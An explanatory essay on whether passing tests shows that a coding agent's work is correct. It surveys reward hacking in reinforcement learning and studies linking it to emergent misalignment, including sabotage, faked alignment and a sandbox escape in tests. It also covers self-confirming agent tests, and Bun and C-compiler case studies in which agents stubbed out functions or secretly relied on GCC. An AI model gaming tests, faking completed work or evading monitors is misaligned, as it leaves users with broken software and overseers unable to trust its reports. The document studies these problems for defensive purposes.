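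Training may still encourage overfitting even though overfitted attempts pass less often. If 30 per cent of attempts overfit and 51.62 per cent of those pass, about 15 per cent of all attempts overfit and still receive the reward, which is roughly a quarter of all rewards. Training also compares attempts at the same task. If agents overfit mainly on hard tasks, where other attempts fail even more often, an overfitted attempt may score above the average for its task. The table doesn't show whether this happens, because it doesn't compare attempts at the same task.

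To discourage shortcuts, the team added a monitor that reads the full record of each attempt, including commands, files opened and network use. The monitor reduces the reward when the record matches a known pattern, such as opening the original pull request. After each stage of training, another agent searches recent attempts for new shortcuts and adds them to the monitor's list. The team compared models trained with and without the monitor on three versions of SWE-bench. The last row of the table adds the two rows above it.

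| Average over three benchmarks | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the monitor, passed or not | 37.76% | 1.31% |
| Passed, but flagged | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed and not flagged | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

In the run without the monitor, total passes stayed high late in training while unflagged passes fell sharply. Anyone who looked only at the total pass rate would have chosen the model from that run.

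The Qwen team evaluated its own models and counted shortcuts with the same monitor that had penalised them in training, so the count would miss any shortcut not on the monitor's list. Code that passes without being flagged can also be wrong for any of the ordinary reasons, since the tests are the same. The paper's introduction credits the improvement to both the monitor and the task filter, but the comparison in the table varies only the monitor.

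### When learning to exploit tests changes other behaviour

In a November 2025 paper, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that a model that learned to exploit coding tests also misbehaved in situations unrelated to the tests, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes how Anthropic set this up. The researchers first told the model about the exploits, either in its instructions or by training it on invented documents, such as blog posts and news articles, that described them. The model then went through reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training, where the exploits worked. The misbehaviour that followed included sabotage, cooperating with malicious people and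 faking agreement with the developer's aims.

Three measures reduced the effect. The first prevented the model from learning the exploits, and the second made its safety training more varied. The third, inoculation prompting, tells the model during training that exploiting the tests is acceptable. This is meant to let the model learn the exploit without also learning to break rules.

Other experiments give this last measure mixed support. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compared it with two ways of penalising detected exploits, using a small Qwen model that could overwrite its tests. The best method did about as well as training without the loophole. But Jose and Stastny found in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) that training a model on documents that present reward hacking as acceptable did not prevent the wider misalignment once the model learned to hack.

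Golechha and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, repeated Anthropic's experiment with four openly available models on programming contest problems with three known exploits. When the instructions described the exploits and told the models not to use them, all four still learned to use them in most settings. When the models learned about the exploits only from about 70,000 invented documents, the two Olmo models learned to exploit the tests and the two GPT-OSS models did not.

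The wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. In the runs that relied on documents alone, the worst model misbehaved at an average rate of 12.8 per cent across six tests, and most of that came from one test, Frame Colleague. Some models also scored worse after being given the documents but before any reinforcement learning, which Anthropic had not found. Rewarding the exploits can't explain all of the change in those models.

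In August 2026, according to Exame (2026), Anthropic trained another model in programming environments with known loopholes. The model learned to exploit them, and in simulated cybersecurity tests it also escaped an isolated area and tried to obtain credentials. Exame stresses that Anthropic designed the study to investigate such behaviour, and that the results don't mean agents in normal use are looking for ways around their tasks.

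### Can good character training prevent it?

Developers also train models to follow a written set of principles. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested whether a model still follows such principles after being rewarded for breaking them. They taught OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b a set of rules that included never gaming an evaluation, then trained it in coding environments that rewarded gaming the evaluation.

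ImpossibleBench includes contest problems whose tests were altered to contradict the task. On these problems, reinforcement learning raised the hacking rate of the model without the rules from 3 to 38 per cent. The models with the rules also learned to hack. Adding questions that rewarded following the rules, which made up about a quarter of each training step, did not reduce hacking on these tasks. On short written tasks unlike the coding environments, the models with the rules still hacked about half as often as the model without them.

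The researchers also had language models monitor the attempts. On the larger SWE-bench tasks, the monitors caught a smaller share of hacks by the models with the rules. Those models seem to have hacked on tasks where hacking was harder to spot.

Yet severe misbehaviour of the kind Anthropic reported stayed near zero. Lying in answer to factual questions, a milder measure, rose for one model with the rules, but it also rose after training on bug-fixing tasks that nobody had deliberately made exploitable. The study covers one model of moderate size, and the hacking experiment was a harsh test of the rules because every coding environment in it was exploitable.

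These experiments are stronger evidence that rewards can teach a model to exploit tests than that such exploitation usually spreads to unrelated misbehaviour. Ordinary training has loopholes, but most tasks can also be solved honestly, and developers try to close the loopholes they find. The Qwen results show that agents find shortcuts without first being taught to. OpenAI writes on its alignment blog that models from several leading developers reason during training about what their grader will reward, without special prompting. This reasoning does not show that they go on to exploit the grader or misbehave elsewhere.

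### Does every fixed reward stop working?

*The Verification Horizon* concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as models become more capable, so developers must keep improving their checks. The late fall in unflagged passes fits this claim, as does a result in Gupta and Joshi's survey. When a model judged answers without a reference solution, the share of wrong answers it rejected fell from 68 to 17 per cent as the model writing them became stronger, though nobody was training the writer against that judge. Another study trained a judge to reject the tricks that had fooled it, but a new search found other tricks that got past it 9 to 31 per cent of the time.

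However, the Qwen team's experiment compares a monitor that the team kept updating with no monitor. To show that the updates were necessary, the team would also need to test a monitor that stayed the same throughout training, because part of the improvement might have come from the first version of the list.

Better checks can also remove a problem for a long time. When the Qwen team trained models to write web pages, judges that read the code and looked at still images rewarded longer and longer programs. A judge that operated the page in a browser gave better results, and program length stayed stable. In Zhang's experiment, a quick audit before training predicted which tasks would reward wrong code, so a developer could repair those tasks first. Repairs need checking too, because some of the generated tests in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) rejected correct programs.

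Instructions are less effective at preventing cheating during training than they are with a finished agent. Stricter instructions almost entirely stopped GPT-5 from cheating on contest problems when it wasn't being rewarded for passing. In Golechha and colleagues' experiment, the models were clearly told not to use the exploits, but the rewards favoured attempts that used them anyway.

The Qwen team also cites Rice's theorem, which proves that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. This rules out a universal checker, but a developer may need to check only one kind of program on a limited set of inputs. A test of the leap-year function on every year from 1 to 10,000, with the right expected answers, would remain a good reward for those years however capable the model became, as long as the model could not change the test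 or the software that runs it. Most tasks that people give coding agents have no such test.

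## Can an agent write the tests that judge its own work?

In the usual arrangement, as Sion and April describe it, the agent writes its own tests, chooses the expected outputs, interprets the failures and reports that the work is ready. It can find some of its own mistakes this way, but passing its own tests is weak evidence that the code is right.

Suppose a shop accepts returns up to and including the 30th day after purchase, and an agent writes this function:

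```
def can_return(days):
    return days < 30
```

The function wrongly refuses returns on day 30, because `<` should be `<=`. The agent then writes two tests:

```
def test_runs():
    can_return(30)

def test_day_30():
    assert can_return(30) == False
```

In Python, `assert` makes a test fail if the condition after it is false. The first test has no `assert` and ignores the function's answer, so it can fail only if the function crashes. The second test checks the answer, but the agent took the expected value from the code instead of the shop's policy. Both tests pass, and each runs every line of the function, so coverage is 100 per cent.

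| Test | With the faulty function | With the corrected function |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the answer | passes | passes |
| Expects "no" on day 30, as in the code | passes | fails |
| Expects "yes" on day 30, as in the policy | fails | passes |

The test that copied the code does more damage than the empty one, because it fails as soon as somebody corrects the function.

### What agents' test files check

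Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, measured how often agents write tests with little or no checking. They examined 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents from December 2024 to July 2025, which added or changed test files 86,156 times. A program graded each change by the checks it added:

- It counted a change as weak if it added no check, or only checks that a result exists, that something is true, that the code called another function, or that the output matches a saved copy.
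- It counted a change as strong if it compared a result with an expected value, or checked for a particular error, type or content.

By this standard, 80.2 per cent of the changes were weak, but that overstates the problem because an agent may edit a test file that already contains good checks. Among new test files, which are a fairer measure, the share with strong checks ranged from 18 per cent for OpenAI Codex to 67 per cent for Claude Code. Codex also opened 65 per cent of the pull requests, so the overall figure mostly describes Codex in mid-2025.

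Agents added strong checks in 18.2 per cent of test-file changes for new features, compared with 25.6 per cent for bug fixes and 24.9 per cent for work on the tests themselves. Banik and colleagues suggest that agents check more when verification is an explicit part of the task. Bug fixes may also be easier to check because bug reports often state the right result, while an agent building a feature has to work it out.

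The grading depends only on the form of a check. In the shop example, the incorrect test, `assert can_return(30) == False`, would count as strong because it compares the result with a value. The correct test, `assert can_return(30)`, would count as weak because it only checks that something is true. The study therefore shows how often agents write specific checks, but not how often those checks are correct.

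### Does the expected value come from the task or from the code?

Other researchers have examined whether models write checks for what a program should do or for what it actually does. Early tools wrote only the check, for tests that already set up and ran the program. *Large Language Models for Unit Testing* (2025), a review, reports the criticism that the evaluation of one such tool, TOGA, generated its tests from correct versions of the programs. A tool that reads correct code can write correct checks by copying what the code does.

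*TOGLL* (2024) trained seven code models on 110 Java projects and tested them on 25 others. The resulting tool wrote about 3.8 times as many correct checks as TOGA, but about a quarter of its checks on values were false alarms, according to *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis, 2024).

Konstantinou and colleagues then tested the influence of the code directly. They showed four models a Java method, sometimes with a planted fault, and a test with a correct check, and asked whether the check was correct. With the fullest context, GPT-4o-mini accepted 60 per cent of the checks when the method was right and 47 per cent when it was faulty. DeepSeek V3's rate fell from 55 to 39 per cent. The checks were correct in both conditions, so the faulty code must have caused the drops.

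The models were more accurate when the tests used meaningful names. When the researchers replaced those names with labels such as "test0" and "var0", GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell by up to 15.4 percentage points. A name like "shouldThrowForExistingPath" shows what the programmer intended.

These models are now old, and many tools of that period gave them little besides the code. *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025) counted 20 approaches to generating checks, of which 75 per cent gave the model the program and 30 per cent gave it a specification.

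Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, studied what happens when a model has to make its tests pass on faulty code. They planted faults in 145 changes that developers had merged into the Python projects SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, keeping only faults that the project's own tests missed and that some other test could catch. Claude Haiku 4.5 saw the faulty code but not the correct version, and had up to six rounds to write a test that covered the change and passed. The researchers then ran each test on both versions.

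| Result of the model's test | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes on faulty code, fails on correct code | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Fails on faulty code, passes on correct code | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Passes on both | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Fails on both | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

Tests that treated the faulty behaviour as correct were 3.5 to 6.5 times as common as tests that exposed the fault. In one SciPy example, the fault reversed a check for a missing optimiser, so a call with the default settings raised an error. The model wrote a test that passed only if the call raised that error.

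The tests in the second row had exposed the bug. A typical test-writing tool would have thrown them away, because it keeps only tests that pass on the current code. An agent that edits a failing test until it passes can also lose evidence of a bug.

Charoosaei and colleagues followed the tests that recorded faults as correct behaviour through up to 14 months of later changes to the projects, and 83 to 91 per cent still accepted their fault at the end. The projects' own tests eventually caught 36 per cent of these faults in SciPy, but only 6 per cent in Qiskit and 8 per cent in pandas.

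The percentages apply to small artificial faults that had already escaped the project's tests, so they don't measure how many model-written tests are wrong in general. The experiment also used a small model and assumed that nobody reviewed its tests. An agent can work out expected values from a task description if it has one and understands it.

### When the code and the tests share a misunderstanding

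Suppose the shop's policy says "returns within 30 days", meaning 30 days from delivery, and the agent assumes 30 days from purchase. It implements that assumption correctly and tests days 29, 30 and 31 against the same assumption. Every test passes, and the suite would catch any small fault planted in the function. But a customer whose parcel took a week to arrive gets only 23 days after delivery to return it, instead of 30.

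Weyuker saw such misunderstandings as a reason to have someone other than the programmer do the testing. Sion and April express the same problem in symbols. If *S* is the specification and *Ŝ* is the agent's reading of it, tests based on *Ŝ* can show only that the code agrees with *Ŝ*. Where *Ŝ* differs from *S*, the code can pass the tests even though both are wrong.

Generating more code and tests doesn't necessarily help. CodeT, an early system that Sion and April cite, ranks several candidate programs by how well they agree with tests that a model generated. This can filter out mistakes that appear in only a few programs. But if the model usually misreads the task in the same way, the wrong programs will agree with the wrong tests and rank highest.

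Having a second agent write the tests helps only if it doesn't misread the task in the same way as the first. It may pick up the misreading from the first agent's code, tests or explanations, or make the same mistake on its own.

### Do separate programmers make separate mistakes?

The same question arose for human programmers with N-version programming, which takes a majority vote among several versions of a program. Its advantage depends on the versions failing independently. If two programs each fail independently on one input in 1,000, both should fail on one input in a million.

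*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 programs to the same specification, which was to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million random inputs.

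Each program was very reliable on its own, but two or more failed on the same input substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 per cent confidence level, though only for the problem in their experiment. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers accused them of misdescribing it.

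*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with five coding agents, 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 entry tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million test inputs. If their failures were independent, the expected number would be 115.

Many of the programs made the same mistake. The specification requires programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which depends on the smallest circle that contains them. These programs instead used the circle through all three points, which can be much larger if the points are almost in a line. In 87 of the 158 pairs of faulty programs from different agents, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

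Combining programs still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. However, one very poor program caused more than half of all the single-program failures. Without it, the average would have been about 173, so much of the gain came from outvoting that program.

A second agent that writes tests is much like a second programmer. It may catch a careless slip in the first agent's code, but both may misread a confusing part of the task, even if they use different models. Ron and colleagues provide only indirect evidence about testers, because they studied programs for a single task and did not ask agents to write tests.

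### Conditions for independent evidence

Sion and April propose rules for separating the agent that builds the software from an agent that verifies it:

- The builder's own tests never count as sufficient evidence.
- The verifier writes its first tests from the specification, before it sees the code. It may then read the code and add more tests.
- The builder never sees the verifier's tests. It receives only examples of inputs on which the program fails.
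- The verifier reports faults but does not repair them, because that would make it a second builder.
- A person decides whether to release the software, using a report that lists what remains unverified.

They also want the verifier to be outside the builder's control and to gain nothing from the builder's success. Before any code exists, a person should approve a list of what the tests must show, for example that retrying a payment never charges the customer twice.

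Their experiment tested only part of this scheme. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small web services and wrote its own tests. A fresh session of the same model, which had not seen the builder's conversation or tests, then wrote a second set, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote a third. The researchers ran each set of tests on versions of the services with 46 planted faults. The table gives averages over five runs per service.

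| Who wrote the tests | Planted faults caught |
|---|---|
| The builder | 85.1% |
| Fresh session, specification only | 90.6% |
| Fresh session, specification and code | 93.7% |
| Fresh session, first without the code and then with it | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.5, first without the code and then with it | 85.1% |

The builder's tests and those from the best fresh session did equally well on 34 of the 46 faults. The fresh session's tests did better on 11 and worse on one, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. One planted fault changed the identifier that lets the payment service recognise a repeated request. The specification ties this identifier to the user, and the builder's code did so correctly. But the builder's tests never checked this, so they missed a version that tied the identifier to the login session.

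GPT-5.5 did worse than the fresh Claude session on 13 faults and better on none. This is the most direct measurement of whether a different model makes a better tester, but it compares only two models, and GPT-5.5 may just have been worse at writing these tests.

The study couldn't show whether a separate verifier corrects the builder's misunderstandings, because every program the builder wrote was correct. That may also be why tests based on the code did so well. When Charoosaei and colleagues gave their model faulty code, it often wrote tests that required the faulty behavior. Their result is stronger evidence for writing tests before seeing the code.

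Some evidence suggests that a verifier can notice an ambiguity before anyone guesses wrong. The researchers deliberately left open whether a payment request could have an empty identifier. The fresh Claude sessions that read the specification first asked about this in 3 of 5 runs in one condition and 5 of 5 in the other, while the builder and GPT-5.5 never did.

Some independent tests were also wrong. Between 0.7 and 2.3 per cent of the verifiers' tests rejected correct code, mostly because they required something that the specification left open. At a rate of 0.7 per cent, a suite of 100 tests has about an even chance of containing at least one such test. If passing every test had been the only requirement for release, the tests from the best fresh session would have blocked 8 of 15 correct programs.

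That figure excludes errors in the researchers' own test software, which at first raised it to 14 of 15. Sion and April had allowed the builder to dispute a reported failure, and in one run it recognised that the test software was at fault and left its own code unchanged.

### What an agent gains from writing tests

The builder's tests caught 85 per cent of the planted faults, and on one of the three services they did as well as the tests from the fresh Claude sessions. An agent's tests can therefore protect well against later changes that break working code.

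An agent's own tests can expose mistakes in new code when the code and the test disagree. Suppose an agent misreads 10 of 100 tasks and makes a coding error in 20 others. Its tests reveal 15 of the coding errors, and it fixes them. The number of wrong programs falls from 30 to 15. All 100 now pass their tests, including the 15 wrong ones, 10 of which come from misread tasks. More tests by the same agent might find the other five coding errors but are unlikely to reveal a misreading.

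Evidence that agents do better work by writing their own tests is weak. When Ahmed and colleagues let a model revise patches against its own tests, the net gain was five correct patches. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found no clear benefit from writing new test files on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 wrote them for 2.4 per cent of the tasks and solved 71.8 per cent, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them for 97.6 per cent and solved 63.4 per cent.

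Differences between models could explain that contrast, so Chen and colleagues also changed the instructions. They asked two models that had written fewer test files to write more, and asked two that had written many not to write any.

| Model | New instruction | Tasks solved before, out of 500 | Tasks solved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 359 | 359 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 371 | 366 |
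| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no tests | 317 | 304 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no tests | 300 | 291 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. With the new instruction, GPT-5.2 solved 27 tasks it had failed before but failed 27 it had solved before. Without new test files, Kimi read about half as much text, which makes its runs cheaper. But Kimi's results are consistent with a loss of up to 6.4 percentage points, so the tests may have been useful. All four models could still run the projects' existing tests, so the experiment doesn't show how they would do without any.

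Many of the test files were mainly for printing values rather than checking them. In files from the five models that wrote them regularly, lines that printed a value outnumbered lines that checked one. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged about 20 print lines and 5 checks on the tasks it solved. An agent that prints the value of `can_return(30)` and compares it with the shop's policy may notice the bug before writing down an expected answer.

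## When is passing the tests enough to call the work done?

A passing test suite can give an agent a reason to stop and a user evidence that the result is right. Almost any suite the agent can pass will work as a stopping signal. For example, an agent can pass the leap-year tests for 2023, 2024 and 2000 with either the Gregorian rule or a lookup table, and it would stop in both cases. The strength of the user's evidence depends on where the tests came from and how far the agent could alter them. It can therefore be sensible to let an agent stop when the tests pass and still check its work before using it.

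### The case for relying on tests

A computer can easily rerun a test suite after every change, while a human reviewer has to reread the code each time. A mature suite also contains knowledge that no single reviewer has, because whenever developers fix a fault and add a test for it, the suite checks for that fault from then on, even after those developers have left.

Agents also do worse without tests. Those that rebuilt Microsoft's data table without test feedback stopped with many of the required behaviours missing.

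Passing the tests is the best sign that the work is done when a large test suite existed before the agent started, or when a trusted program can supply the right answers. Two 2026 projects by Anthropic employees come close to this ideal.

### Porting Bun from Zig to Rust

Bun is a toolkit for running, building and testing JavaScript programs. Bun's founder, Jarred Sumner (2026), describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* how agents translated it from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days in May. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and made the model that did the translation.

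The old program had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. In Zig, programmers release memory by hand, and the team kept finding crashes and leaks caused by mistakes in doing so. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes. The work went roughly like this:

1. Sumner spent about three hours with Claude writing rules for turning Zig patterns into Rust.
2. Agents translated three files as a trial, and then all 1,448. Two other agents looked for faults in each translation, without access to the translator's reasoning.
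3. Agents worked through about 16,000 compiler errors.
4. Agents ran the test suite and fixed failures until every test passed on all six platforms.

At their peak the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. A reviewer who reads 400 lines an hour would need more than three hours to read one minute's output.

The team reused its existing tests from the Zig version. They are written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so they don't depend on the language Bun is written in. On Linux, the suite had 60,624 tests containing about 1.39 million checks, and few projects have a comparable one.

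Sumner still had to intervene when agents met a goal without doing the work. Asked to get every part of the program to compile, they replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. They also wrote long comments to justify workarounds, so he told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation.

Before merging the Rust port, Sumner checked that the tests were actually running, tried commands on his own machine and read much of the Rust alongside the original Zig. He had also decided to port everything at once, keep the old architecture and merge without releasing. Passing every test made him confident enough to commit to the rewrite, but not to release it to all users.

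Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test, but Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust*, a Dutch news report, mentions critics who say that some tests were changed so that the Rust version would pass. Both statements can be true, because a changed test has been neither skipped nor deleted. Some changes would be reasonable. One test expected an error when Bun read data nested 25,000 levels deep, but the Rust version needed less memory for each level and read the data successfully. The expected error reflected a limit of the old program. Settling the dispute would require comparing every changed test with its old version.

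### What the Bun tests missed

By July, Sumner knew of 19 faults that the port had introduced, and the team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Zig's `assert` runs whatever is inside its brackets, while Rust removes `debug_assert!` and everything inside it from release builds. One `debug_assert!` contained the code that registered a file for automatic reloading, so reloading worked in debug builds but sometimes broke in release builds.

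Another fault came from a placeholder. The Zig program set aside space for long file names in blocks of 2,048, but the translated code used blocks of 64 until a later phase of the work. This cut the maximum number of names from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects exceeded it.

A test suite mostly reflects the mistakes that earlier programmers made or feared. Bun's developers had little reason to test for mistakes that only a translation would introduce. The old program was also an imperfect reference. Sumner lists 128 bugs in the last Zig release that the Rust version fixes.

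After the merge, the team completed 11 rounds of AI security review and began fuzzing Bun's parsers, the parts that read code and data files. By July the fuzzer had run them 100 billion times, which led to about 15 proposed fixes for people to review.

Bun 1.4, the first stable version in Rust, was released on 20 August, 98 days after the merge (Bun, 2026). Critics took the wait as a sign that the rewrite had not been finished in May. Lockwood (2026) argues in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* that Sumner's figure of $165,000 for the model's work before the merge leaves out later work and the cost of running the checks. Piirainen lists a series of missed release dates in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*. The release also contained many new features and fixes, so the delay is an imprecise measure of the port's problems.

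Evidence from outside the suite was also favourable. The database company Prisma had encountered a memory leak and a connection fault in the Zig version, and neither recurred when it retested them on a preview of the Rust version. Claude Code had used the Rust version since June, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) confirmed by inspecting the released program.

More faults appeared after the stable release. Bun's notes for version 1.4.1 list at least 14 fixes for regressions in 1.4.0. One regression made web requests with a time limit of four seconds or less give up too early, and another could cut off the end of a download. The port had passed more than a million checks, yet it caused at least 19 faults. The full number is unknown because the notes don't separate faults caused by the port from those caused by other changes.

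### A C compiler checked against GCC

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026), Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini described how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler from scratch in two weeks for just under $20,000. The compiler can build version 6.9 of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three types of processor.

Carlini had no earlier version to copy, but C has good test suites and a trusted compiler, GCC. He collected test suites, wrote scripts that built open-source programs, and added tests when he saw the agents making mistakes. Once the agents' compiler passed 99 per cent of the tests, each agent tried to compile a different real program, such as the database SQLite.

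The kernel was harder, because it is one huge program that either works or doesn't. All 16 agents hit the same fault and overwrote each other's repairs. Carlini then used GCC to divide the problem:

1. Compile most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler.
2. Run the kernel. If it works, look for the fault in other files.
3. If it doesn't, recompile some of the suspect files with GCC and try again, until few suspects remain.

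Each agent could now work on faults in a different file. Some faults appeared only when the new compiler had built two particular files together, so the agents also had to search for such pairs.

The finished compiler passed 99 per cent of the tests in most of the suites. But the code it produced ran more slowly than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations turned off, and new features and fixes frequently broke existing functionality. SpecBench later showed that the compiler also accepted many invalid programs.

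Carlini's loop had no completion signal. It restarted each agent forever, with instructions to continue until the work was perfect, so Carlini had to decide when the project was over. He warns that with unsupervised agents "it is easy to see tests pass and assume the job is done". By late July, according to Lockwood, nobody had added to the compiler's code for months. Carlini built the compiler to measure what models could do, so this doesn't make the experiment a failure, but users of a real compiler would need someone to maintain it.

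### What people have to judge, and what it costs

Tests can check only decisions that somebody has already made. Bun's test suite could not show whether moving to Rust was worthwhile or whether the team could maintain a million new lines of code. Chris Lattner, who created the compiler toolkit LLVM, reviewed the code of Carlini's compiler. According to Willison's summary, Lattner was generally impressed and concluded that design and stewardship matter more as AI automates implementation.

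People also change their minds when they see a result. Suppose a shop asks for a page where customers can return goods by entering an order number. When the page is ready, the owner realises that people who received goods as a gift don't have the number. The page would pass tests based on the request, but it isn't what the shop needs.

Human review is slow. Lockwood counted 2,475 open pull requests from Bun's automated account on 27 July, up from 1,277 on 9 July. At ten minutes each, one person would need about ten working weeks to read them all.

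Reviewers also disagree, and maintainers who reviewed patches for METR rejected some that their own projects had already merged. Reviewers miss errors too. For example, each of the faulty tasks that OpenAI later found in SWE-bench Verified had passed review by three engineers.

This is a reason to save human attention for what tests can't check, such as whether the task was the right one. Reviewers also catch more if they know what the tests have already covered.

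### Conditions for relying on a pass

The earlier formula for the chance that a passing attempt is right depends on *w*, the probability that a wrong attempt passes. Four conditions keep *w* low, and a fifth limits the damage when a wrong attempt passes.

- The verdicts come from a trusted reference, such as an established program, a published standard or a suite that people have relied on for years. Without one, the tests may require wrong code.
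- Someone other than the agent wrote the tests before the code existed. Otherwise the tests may share the agent's misreading of the task.
- The user holds back some tests, including cases that combine features, where SpecBench found large gaps.
- The agent cannot alter the tests or the software that runs them. Read-only tests still allow special-casing, which is another reason to hold some back.
- A wrong result would do little harm, or someone could reverse the harm.

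If a held-out test fails and the user shows the agent the failure, a later pass on that test is weaker evidence that the revised code is correct, so the user needs new cases.

A simple calculation shows how the harm matters. Let *q* be the probability that a passing result is wrong, *L* the cost of using a wrong result, *C* the cost of an extra check and *d* the share of faults that this check finds. The extra check is worth its cost if

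*q* × *d* × *L* > *C*.

If *q* is 10 per cent and an hour's review finds half of all faults, the review saves time on average when a wrong result would waste more than 20 hours of work. Passing the same tests can therefore be enough for one user and not for another.

Bun's port met most of these conditions. The test suite was older than the Rust code, and separating the merge from the release limited the harm. But the agents worked against the whole suite until it passed, so no tests were held out. The 19 faults are the kind that held-out tests might have found.

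The team later took more care with another program. *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) introduces a type checker, a tool that finds certain errors in TypeScript code without running it. It is a port of Microsoft's checker and passes all 51,210 of the official conformance tests, but Sumner writes that such tests "aren't enough" for a program this complex. The team therefore deliberately misconfigured 72 open-source projects, for instance by leaving out files they needed, and compared the new checker's output with that of the official one. Every error had to match in file, line, column and error code. Many developers' projects are in some state of disrepair, so this test resembles real use more closely than a tidy suite does.

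### Three tasks

The table applies the conditions to three ordinary requests.

| | Format converter | Bug fix in a live service | New feature from a vague request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted reference | The old converter | The bug report, and the existing tests for everything else | None until the user decides what they want |
| Tests written before the code | Real files and their known conversions | A test that reproduces the bug | Only for features that already exist |
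| Held-out tests | Easy to set aside | Hard, if the bug depends on timing or load | Not possible for the new feature |
| Harm from a miss | Small, if the user keeps the original files | Large and immediate | Mostly wasted work, if the user looks at the result |
| What a pass justifies | Using the converter | Review, then a gradual release | Showing the user a draft |

Suppose a company is replacing a program that converts customer records from one file format to another. Before the agent starts, the company sets aside 3,000 randomly chosen files. When the agent has finished, the company runs both converters on those files. If every output matches, the company can use the 3/*n* rule from earlier to conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the converters disagree on fewer than 0.1 per cent of files of the same kind. It can then reasonably call the work done.

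If the old converter no longer runs, the company can convert each file to the new format and back, then compare the result with the original. This is weaker evidence, because a converter that reads 03/04/2026 as 4 March when the author meant 3 April, and makes the same mistake on the way back, returns the original date and passes. Someone who knows where the files came from would need to look at some of them.

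Suppose a live service charges customers twice when their connection drops and their browser repeats the request. The test should send the same request twice and expect one charge. It should also fail on the old code, or it hasn't reproduced the bug. An agent could pass this test by ignoring only repeats that arrive within one second, but real repeats may take longer, so customers could still be charged twice.

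The fix is probably short enough to review in minutes, and one wrong line could wrongly charge thousands of people, so an extra check is clearly worth the time. The company can then release the fix to one customer in a hundred and watch the number of double charges. If the fix is wrong, the company can restore the old code in minutes, but somebody has to refund the charges.

Suppose a manager makes a vague request, asking an agent to "make the monthly report easier to read". The existing tests can show that the totals are still right. Any test the agent writes for the new layout reflects only the agent's guess about what the manager would find readable. Once it has a working draft, the agent should stop and show it to the manager, because it needs the manager's feedback, not more tests, to improve that guess. If the manager wants totals first, someone can write a test for that and use it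 to check later changes.

### When the task cannot be done as specified

A correct solution exists in all three examples, but some tasks have none, because the tests contradict the request, the request contradicts itself, or the agent lacks something it needs. On such tasks, an agent that can only pass or fail will either keep failing or pass in a way the user didn't want.

If the tests reject every correct solution, any attempt that passes must be wrong, and retrying makes such a pass more likely. If each wrong attempt has a 1 per cent chance of passing, an agent that makes 100 independent attempts has a 63 per cent chance of at least one pass. The agent therefore needs a way to report that the task cannot be done as specified. In ImpossibleBench, GPT-5 cheated far less often when it was given a similar option.

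Carlini's compiler is a real example. Linux on ordinary PCs starts up with a small piece of 16-bit code that must fit in 32 kilobytes, but the agents' compiler produced more than 60. Carlini had asked for a compiler with no dependencies, yet the finished one calls GCC for this step, which he describes as cheating. A user who saw only that the kernel started would not know about the call to GCC. An agent that could report a third outcome could have said that the compiler met every requirement it had tested except this one, and left the choice to Carlini.

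Current tools support this only in part. The model that judges a `/goal` condition in Claude Code can return "impossible", but only after the working agent has shown the conflict in the conversation. A blocking script can't return that verdict. In Codex, a goal that runs out of budget stays incomplete, and the user can't tell from that whether the task was impossible or just long.

Any agent can also end its turn by saying it could not do the task. A person will read that message, but a program that started the agent may not. Anthropic's software for developers reports success whenever a run ends normally, so an honest refusal can look the same as a finished task. A developer can avoid this by requiring the agent to return a separate status whose allowed values include "cannot be done as specified".

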